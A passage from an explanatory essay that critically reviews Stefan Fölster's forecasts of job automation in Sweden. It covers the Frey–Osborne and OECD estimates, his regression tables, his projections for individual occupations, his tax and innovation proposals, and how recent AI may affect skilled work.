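Fölster's proposals rest on a view of economic history. Before industrialisation, he writes, people without special skills were worth little to employers. Factories changed this, because an untrained worker with a machine could outcompete a craftsman. Demand for labour became so strong that states could tax work heavily and pile rules on employers without causing mass unemployment. If machines no longer need anyone to run them, that period may be ending. He drew four conclusions for Sweden:

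1. **A sharper innovation policy.** Sweden should put more money into solving defined problems, as the American defence research agency DARPA did with its contests for self-driving cars, and less into universities. Fölster cites a study by Block and Keller, who found that universities produced only about 6 percent of the most important American innovations over 40 years.
2. **An innovation policy for skills.** When occupations become obsolete faster, people need to retrain faster. Fölster had little faith in existing labour-market training and wanted schools and course providers to try digital teaching, test it and drop what failed.
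3. **Other taxes than those on work.** Labour may not remain the main tax base. The state could tax consumption more, especially where it harms health or the environment, phase out tax relief on interest, and carefully raise fees for public services.
4. **More weight on growth.** Politicians had long thought that welfare services depended on how many people worked. If robots do more of the work, what counts is whether the country can afford the robots.

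The first proposal returns to the problem Fölster studied in 1991, since a prize pays only for results. He developed it in a report for the Swedish Competition Authority, *Innovationstävlingar med krav på tekniksprång* (2018) ("Innovation Contests That Require Technological Leaps"). A contest suits cases where an invention would be worth much more to society than to the inventor and the organiser can set a measurable goal without choosing the technology. He found almost no Swedish contests of this kind and acknowledged that research on them was limited.

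The tax proposal depends more on the forecast. If demand for ordinary labour falls permanently, taxes on work will raise less revenue and do more damage. But the 53 percent estimate covers only the work machines could take over, not the work that might replace it, so it cannot establish that demand will fall. Fölster had also argued against high taxes long before he wrote about robots.

Fölster's own survey of the past was fairly reassuring. Wage differences in Sweden had hardly grown since about 2000, and labour's share of national income had been stable since the 1980s. He suggested that reforms might have offset the effects of technology, and pointed to Germany and Switzerland as other countries that had reformed and done well. A handful of countries is too few to establish that reforms had this effect, and technology may have done less harm than he assumed.

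### The task-based estimates

The main objection to the Frey–Osborne method is that people in the same occupation do different tasks. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), an OECD working paper, took this into account for 21 countries. The researchers used a survey in which workers described the tasks they did at work. They estimated how these tasks were related to Frey and Osborne's probabilities among American workers, then used that relationship to predict a risk for each individual in every country.

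In the new estimate, only 9 percent of American workers had at least a 70 percent risk of automation, down from 47 percent. The Swedish share was 1.5 percentage points lower, between 7 and 8 percent.

Two of the paper's examples are groups near the top of Fölster's table. Frey and Osborne gave American retail salespeople a 92 percent risk of automation, but only 4 percent of them worked with neither teamwork nor face-to-face contact. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98 percent risk, and about a quarter of them worked with neither.

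The paper also casts doubt on Fölster's explanation for Sweden's higher figure. The researchers found that Sweden's mix of industries lowered its share of high-risk workers by half a percentage point relative to the United States, and its mix of occupations made no difference. Sweden may also have automated much of its industry already. The Swedish central bank's *Teknologisk utveckling och förändringar på arbetsmarknaden* (2019) reported 240 robots per 10,000 employees, well above the American level.

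Other researchers had applied the American probabilities to their own countries much as Fölster did. The OECD paper lists results of 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. Finland and Sweden have similar economies, so the 18-point gap between their estimates suggests that the results depend a good deal on how each researcher translated the probabilities and counted jobs.

### What can be said for the estimate

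Comparing 53 percent with 7 percent exaggerates the disagreement, because the 7 percent is the share of people whose risk is above 70 percent, while Fölster's figure is an average risk. A statistical model like the one in the OECD paper normally moves individual predictions towards the middle, so far fewer people end up above 70 percent even though the average stays about the same. Some of this movement reflects real differences between jobs, and some comes from imprecise data, since the survey recorded only broad occupational groups and the researchers had to guess which of several probabilities belonged to each worker.

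Contact with customers also protects jobs less than it seems to. A shop assistant who talks to people all day may still lose the job if customers start buying online, because selling online doesn't require a machine that can hold a conversation.

Some Swedish evidence supports the ranking of occupations by automation risk. In *Digitization-Based Automation and Occupational Dynamics*, Gardberg and Heyman found that occupations with a higher risk lost share of both employment and wages in Sweden between 1996 and 2013, within companies as well as across the private sector. The study period ends before Fölster's forecast begins, so the findings provide little evidence about how quickly jobs would be automated.

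Swedish economists who study job polarisation would dispute part of Fölster's ranking. They hold that computers replace routine work in the middle of the wage scale, but not work at either end. According to a summary of this research published by SNS (2020), computers cannot replace cleaners or caretakers. In Fölster's table, cleaners have a risk of 64 percent, and the group that includes caretakers has a risk of 75 percent.

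A later estimate by Arbetsförmedlingen, the Swedish public employment service, came closer to Fölster's in scale. The agency expected automation to take over 21 percent of all hours worked within ten years, equal to just over a million jobs. At the same pace, the share would reach nearly 40 percent in twenty years. Hours are a better unit than occupations because a job can lose some of its tasks and still exist. The agency also expected 1.3 million new jobs by 2030.

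### From automation risk to AI exposure

All these estimates rest on what researchers in 2013 thought would be hard to automate. Frey and Osborne considered it unlikely that computers would replace highly creative or social work within a decade or two, and they noted that chat programs could not pass for human even in plain text. Much of this no longer holds, because language models converse, write and program well. Cleaning and building work still mostly need people, so a list drawn up today would be unlikely to put the risk of automation at 12 percent for computer specialists and 73 percent for construction workers.

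Researchers in 2025 and 2026 usually measure "exposure" to AI instead of the probability that an occupation disappears. Many still start with task descriptions like those in O*NET, rate whether current AI could do each task or greatly speed it up, and add up the ratings for each occupation. Others look at records of what people use AI for. A high score means that AI could change the work a lot, whether by replacing the worker or by helping.

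Bergh and Wernberg (2025) complain in *AI kommer att ta våra jobb* ("AI Will Take Our Jobs") that readers often miss that distinction. People take "affected by" to mean "threatened by" and discuss how to protect the exposed jobs, although AI may make those workers more productive and eventually better paid. An occupation with little exposure can still shrink if AI changes how others work around it. Bergh and Wernberg also point out that exposure studies, like Fölster's table, cover only occupations that already exist.

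## What did Fölster conclude about new jobs, and how have the forecasts fared?

In the 2015 sequel to the automation report, Fölster wrote that job losses were only part of automation's effect on employment. Most economists assumed that automation would also bring new jobs, as it had since the industrial revolution, but hardly anyone had studied which jobs those might be. He used changes in Swedish employment between 2006 and 2011 to try to estimate both losses and gains. He estimated that automation had already removed about one job in ten, that digital technology and rising incomes had created many new ones, and that economic reforms had made up the rest.

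### Twenty-one experts and four regressions

The risk of losing jobs came from Frey and Osborne, as before. For the new jobs, Fölster asked 21 experts to rate how much each occupation could grow over the next 20 years. A third were computer experts, a third invested in digital companies and a third were economists. They considered three channels:

- building digital technology, including robots
- running digital platforms, and the work that follows from them, such as delivering goods ordered online or handling more products and more complicated rules
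- rising incomes, which increase demand for things like travel, entertainment and personal trainers

The three groups' ratings were very similar, with correlations between 0.82 and 0.91. The groups expected the first channel to matter in only a handful of occupations, so Fölster merged it with the second and called the result "digital workers". He described the ratings as subjective, perhaps even speculative, so he ran regressions to see how well they accounted for the actual change in each occupation's employment.

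This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the experts gave their ratings after the period was over. By then, anyone who followed the Swedish labour market knew that the number of programmers had grown sharply. A good fit may mean that the experts understood how digital technology affects employment, or only that they remembered which occupations had grown.

The table gives the coefficients from the report's appendix. "Young" is the share of an occupation's workers aged 16 to 24.

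| Regression | Constant | Automation risk | Digital workers | Rising incomes | Young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk only | 0.15 | −0.17 | | | |
| Risk and young | 0.14 | −0.30 | | | 0.98 |
| All four factors | −0.09 | −0.11 | 0.65 | 1.34 | 0.93 |
| All four, constant set to zero | 0 | −0.21 | 0.52 | 1.01 | 0.91 |

All the estimates are significant at the 5 percent level except the −0.11, which only reaches the 10 percent level.

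### One job in ten

Fölster estimated job losses by multiplying the coefficients by the average automation risk of 53 percent. The first regression gives a loss of 9 percent in five years and the second about 15 percent. For the private sector alone he got 14 percent.

But the regressions only compare occupations with each other. In the first, an occupation with no automation risk would have grown by 15 percent and one with average risk by 6 percent. The 9 percent is the gap between them. It measures jobs lost to automation only if every occupation would otherwise have grown by 15 percent, which nothing in the data shows.

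Foreign competition and, from 2008, a financial crisis also held back the high-risk occupations, many of which are in manufacturing. The number of machine operators in metal and mineral processing fell by 18 percent in these five years. Fölster acknowledged that the crisis may have affected employment in the period, but he could not separate its effect from that of automation.

The estimate also depends on which other variables are in the equation. When Fölster added the ratings for new jobs, the coefficient shrank to −0.11, which implies a loss of about 6 percent, well below the range he reported.

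Fölster then projected the losses 20 years ahead by multiplying them by four, which gave 36 to 60 percent. This takes the same number of jobs from the original total every five years, although fewer and fewer remain. Suppose there are 1,000 jobs and 15 percent disappear in each five-year period. That leaves 850 after five years, then 723, 614 and finally 522, so the total loss is 478 jobs and not 600. For the two ends of his range, the calculation is:

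$$1-(1-0.09)^4 \approx 0.31 \qquad 1-(1-0.15)^4 \approx 0.48$$

The difference matters because Fölster presented the new result as roughly in line with the earlier forecast of 53 percent, which is within the range of 36 to 60 percent but above the corrected range of 31 to 48 percent.

### Did reforms save Swedish employment?

Despite these losses, the share of Swedes in work held steady. Fölster estimated that automation, digital work, rising incomes and the underlying trend would together have cut employment by about 4 percent over the five years. He therefore concluded that reforms had kept the employment rate up, especially those that created jobs for young people.

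In the regression with all four factors, however, the new jobs outnumber those lost to automation. Digital work adds 2.3 percent and rising incomes 7.4 percent, while automation removes about 6 percent. The total is negative only because of the constant, a fall of 9 percent that none of the factors explains. Fölster found this constant disturbingly large and suggested that other countries might be digitalising and outcompeting Swedish workers. When he reran the regression with the constant set to zero, automation removed about 11 percent and the new jobs added only 7.2 percent. Whether new jobs made up for automation in these years therefore depends on how one treats the unexplained constant.

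The evidence that the reforms worked is indirect, because no variable in the regressions measures them. The centre-right government had cut employers' contributions for young workers and introduced a tax credit on earned income. Occupations with many young workers grew faster, and Fölster took this as a sign that the reforms had worked. But occupations that are growing for any reason hire more beginners, and beginners are mostly young. A more convincing test would compare workers just young enough for the lower contributions with others slightly too old for them.

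He also compared the United States with the EU. The US employment rate fell from about 74 to 67 percent during the 2000s, which he linked to high corporate taxes, heavier regulation and rising health insurance costs for employers. The EU rate rose slightly over the same period, despite the crisis in southern Europe. These comparisons are consistent with his view but can hardly confirm it, because the countries differed in so many other ways.

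### Work that complexity creates

The report's most original argument is that digital systems create work by letting companies make and track far more product variants, which people have to market, sell, install and repair. Fölster used this added complexity to explain why some occupations grew despite a high risk of automation. Between 2006 and 2011, the number of sales staff in specialist shops rose by 19 percent and the number of business sales representatives by 15 percent. The number of cashiers fell by 8 percent, but food shops more than made up for this by hiring people for bakeries, delicatessen counters and large vegetable departments.

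He applied the same idea to rules, arguing that when software makes a complicated regulation easier to live with, there is less resistance to introducing it. Digital tools also make it easier to collect material for a lawsuit and to find loopholes, which leads to more rules. The number of lawyers grew by 18 percent in five years. The number of operations managers grew by 38 percent. In a magazine survey of 963 managers, almost one in three said they spent more than half their working time on administration.

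Some of this work is useful, since a customer may well want the extra variety and a detailed rule may suit people's circumstances better than a crude one. But if two companies each hire another lawyer to fight the same dispute, employment rises by two and the country produces no more than before. Fölster pointed out that the gains from such work go mainly to well-paid people like lawyers and accountants, while people on low pay share the costs. He wanted the state to use digital technology to simplify things, as Min Pension does by showing Swedes all their pension savings in one place.

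The idea is good, but there is little evidence for it. The experts gave a single rating for platforms, deliveries and complexity together, so the regressions cannot isolate the contribution of complexity. The question they were asked also already mentioned more complicated rules as a source of jobs. The number of lawyers can also grow for other reasons. In Fölster's own breakdown, rising incomes account for 7 points of the 25 percent growth that the equation predicted for them.

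His other proposals mostly continued those of 2014, with more emphasis on simpler permits and taxes for new companies. He also repeated that Sweden could not go on paying for welfare mainly by taxing work. Blix (2017) pointed out in *Höga skatter utmanas av digitaliseringen* ("Digitalisation Challenges High Taxes") that taxes on labour provide 60 percent of Swedish public revenue, and that online platforms make it easy to buy services from people in other countries instead. He saw little room for higher taxes on capital, because they would hurt Sweden's competitiveness.

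### The forecast for each occupation

Fölster used the regression to forecast how many people would work in each occupation 20 years later. The table compares some of these forecasts with the number of jobs at risk in the 2014 report.

| Occupational group | Employed in 2011 | Forecast change in 20 years | Jobs at risk (2014 report) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer specialists | 97,787 | +142,385 | 11,791 |
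| Shop sales staff and demonstrators | 207,550 | +130,001 | 196,753 |
| Engineers and technicians | 122,663 | +67,923 | 69,272 |
| Sales representatives, buyers and brokers | 184,721 | +58,341 | 132,572 |
| Business economists, marketing and personnel staff | 105,901 | +40,023 | 50,215 |
| Care workers | 497,400 | +3,573 | 173,019 |
| Vehicle drivers | 99,321 | −6,817 | 79,169 |

In the 2014 report, shop sales staff had more jobs at risk from automation than any other group. A year later Fölster expected them to gain more jobs than any group except computer specialists. Both figures can be right, because the first counts jobs that machines could take over and the second is the net change in jobs.

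The shop forecast is also poorly supported. For 2006–2011, the equation subtracts 20 percentage points for automation and adds 8 for digital work and 9 for rising incomes, a net decline of 3 percent. Yet it predicts growth of 23 percent, because it adds another 26 points for the only other factor, the large share of young workers in shops. For the forecast to come true, whatever raised employment in occupations with many young workers in those years has to keep raising it for another two decades. If the cause was a tax cut, that is unlikely, because a tax cut normally raises employment only once.

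The equation did not fit its own period very well either for the groups at the top of the table. It predicted growth of 58 percent for computer specialists, who actually grew by 20 percent. Shop staff grew by 11 percent, less than half the prediction, and engineers and technicians declined by 3 percent against predicted growth of 18 percent. Some of the data are also unreliable. The number of special-needs teachers fell by 51 percent while a neighbouring group of educators grew by 91 percent, and Fölster suspected that some people had moved from one occupational code to the other.

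Fölster said he was not forecasting unemployment. The calculation assumes that the overall employment rate will develop as it did in 2006–2011, so it covers only which jobs people will have.

### Winners and losers

In September 2015 Fölster published *Robotrevolutionen* with Volante, a book for a wider audience about who wins and who loses in the digital age. In the SSF report from the same year, he sorted Swedish occupations into five groups by pay. Employment in the best-paid group had grown by 19.8 percent, against an average of 7.3 percent. It had grown by 6.3 percent in the lowest-paid group, but by only 2.6 and 2.1 percent in the second and third groups from the bottom.

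This was better than the job polarisation Sweden had seen since the 1990s. The worst-paid occupations kept roughly the same share of employment and did not grow by taking in people who had lost better jobs. But five years is a short time to judge a trend, and these five began with an unusual boom.

Where people live also matters. Fölster used the town of Norrköping to show that a country can have enough new jobs in total and still leave many people without one. In April 2014 three companies there gave notice of 600 job cuts, when unemployment in the town was already about 12 percent. Businesses in nearby Linköping were growing strongly, but they partly wanted people with other skills.

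Fölster returned to winners and losers in *Framtidens jobb* ("Jobs of the Future"), written with Nima Sanandaji, his co-author on *Renaissance for Reforms*. In an interview with the property magazine Fastighetstidningen, Sanandaji said that when computers take over the work of bank branches, big cities gain new and more qualified jobs in finance, while small towns may gain nothing. He advised such towns to stop training people in media and computer games, since the students would move to Stockholm or Uppsala to find work. He suggested they instead use their cheap land and closeness to nature to develop manufacturing, online retail, tourism, farming and forestry. Sanandaji also wanted politicians to steer education more towards the jobs of the future, but Fölster's own forecasts show how hard it is to predict what those jobs will be.

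### Digital policy in Europe

Fölster's later writing on technology has dealt more with trade and security. In *From Digital Protectionism to Digital Alliances* (2023), a report for the think tank Frivärld, he advised the Swedish government on how to use its six months as chair of the Council of the EU. The EU wanted to depend less on foreign chips, cloud services and data centres, and Fölster thought politicians were pursuing this without weighing the costs. By one estimate he cites, building several self-sufficient semiconductor supply chains around the world would cost between 900 billion and 1.2 trillion dollars.

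He also questioned whether digital independence makes a country safer. Estonia keeps a copy of its digital government abroad in case of sabotage or invasion, and Ukraine moved much of its digital infrastructure to foreign servers, out of reach of Russian bombs. These are strong examples, but storing data abroad is safe only while the host country remains an ally. Supporters of digital sovereignty worry that it might not, and Fölster largely takes the alliance with the United States for granted.

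Fölster writes that restrictions on data transfers could cost Europe 2 trillion euros of growth by 2030, as much as Italy produces in a year. That sum is the accumulated difference between a scenario with more restrictions and one in which the EU and its trading partners remove existing barriers, so only part of it is a loss compared with the present. DigitalEurope, a trade association for technology companies, commissioned the study. Fölster also warned that the EU's AI Act, then still a proposal, could be "challenging for most companies". Yet by his own description, only high-risk uses of AI would need approval before going on the market, and other uses could carry a voluntary label.

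He wanted cooperation instead, above all a research alliance he called "EUKUS". He modelled it on the part of the AUKUS defence pact in which Australia, Britain and the United States jointly develop technologies such as AI and quantum systems. He hoped it would give Europe something like DARPA, the American agency whose contests he had praised in 2014. He also demanded that independent reviewers work out what each new EU rule would cost businesses, which echoes his earlier worry about needless complexity. Automation and its effect on jobs hardly come up. A brief search found no statement by Fölster on AI and jobs from 2025 or 2026.

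### The record after twelve years

If 53 percent of Swedish jobs were to disappear at an even pace over the 20 years from 2014, about 32 percent would be gone by now, or 1.5 million of the 4.7 million jobs in 2014. Employment in Sweden has not fallen by nearly that much, but this does not refute the forecast, because new jobs can replace the old ones, and a shop can automate its tills without reducing its staff. The 2014 newspaper headline, about occupations that nobody would need, was much bolder, and eight years before the deadline Sweden still employs shop assistants, drivers and bookkeepers.

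Early observers thought the alarm about jobs was exaggerated. In *Machines, jobs and equality*, Bergström and Wennberg (2016) found no good evidence that technology had so far raised unemployment, though it had changed the kinds of jobs people had. Mälardalen University's *Are we just to lie down and die* (2018) cites a study of Swedish media coverage from 2015, which found some hysteria and frequent reports that half of all jobs were at risk.

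Fölster's forecasts for single occupations are easier to test than the 53 percent figure. He expected about 10,000 fewer cashiers, 21,000 fewer general office staff and 11,000 more lawyers over the 20 years from 2011. Checking them requires Statistics Sweden's figures for each occupation, matched to the codes he used. Even then, a fall in the number of cashiers would not show how many jobs were lost to machines and how many to changes in what people buy.

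Fölster's forecasts for highly educated workers now look the most doubtful because of recent developments in AI. He had expected the number of lawyers to grow by more than 60 percent and the number of computer specialists to more than double, but language models now write both contracts and code. In *Lista*, an article about ten academic occupations that AI may soon take over, Hannasdotter (2026) reports that AI, unlike the major technological shifts of the past, is likely to hit the highly educated hardest. One example is Legora, a Swedish company worth nearly 90 billion kronor, whose AI takes over work from lawyers.

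The complexity argument may or may not still hold for lawyers. AI makes it cheaper to write contracts, complaints and regulations, so there should be more of them. In 2015 that meant more work for lawyers, since a person had to read every document. If AI also reads them, there can be more documents without more lawyers.

Economists are in a similar position. In the 2015 report, Fölster put the risk of automation for economists and business economists at 46 percent, but still expected the occupational group to gain 40,000 jobs. Stenlund (2026), in *Ekonomerna räknade på AI:s påverkan* ("Economists Calculated AI's Impact"), cites *Financial Times* accounts of how AI has reduced the need for economists at universities, public agencies and private companies. AI can now do analysis that used to require large research teams. These are individual accounts rather than employment figures, and they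 concern tasks more than whole occupations. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, similarly says that AI is about to take over many of the tasks within jobs, but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

Fölster's more hopeful scenario also requires people to leave threatened jobs for new ones, but fear of AI may discourage them. According to Arbetsvärlden's *När AI hotar ditt jobb blir den egna stolen allt viktigare* ("When AI Threatens Your Job, Your Own Chair Matters More"), it is rational to keep a secure job when the future looks uncertain, but the labour market may stall if everyone does so. Beginners would then find fewer openings even in occupations where AI has not replaced anyone.
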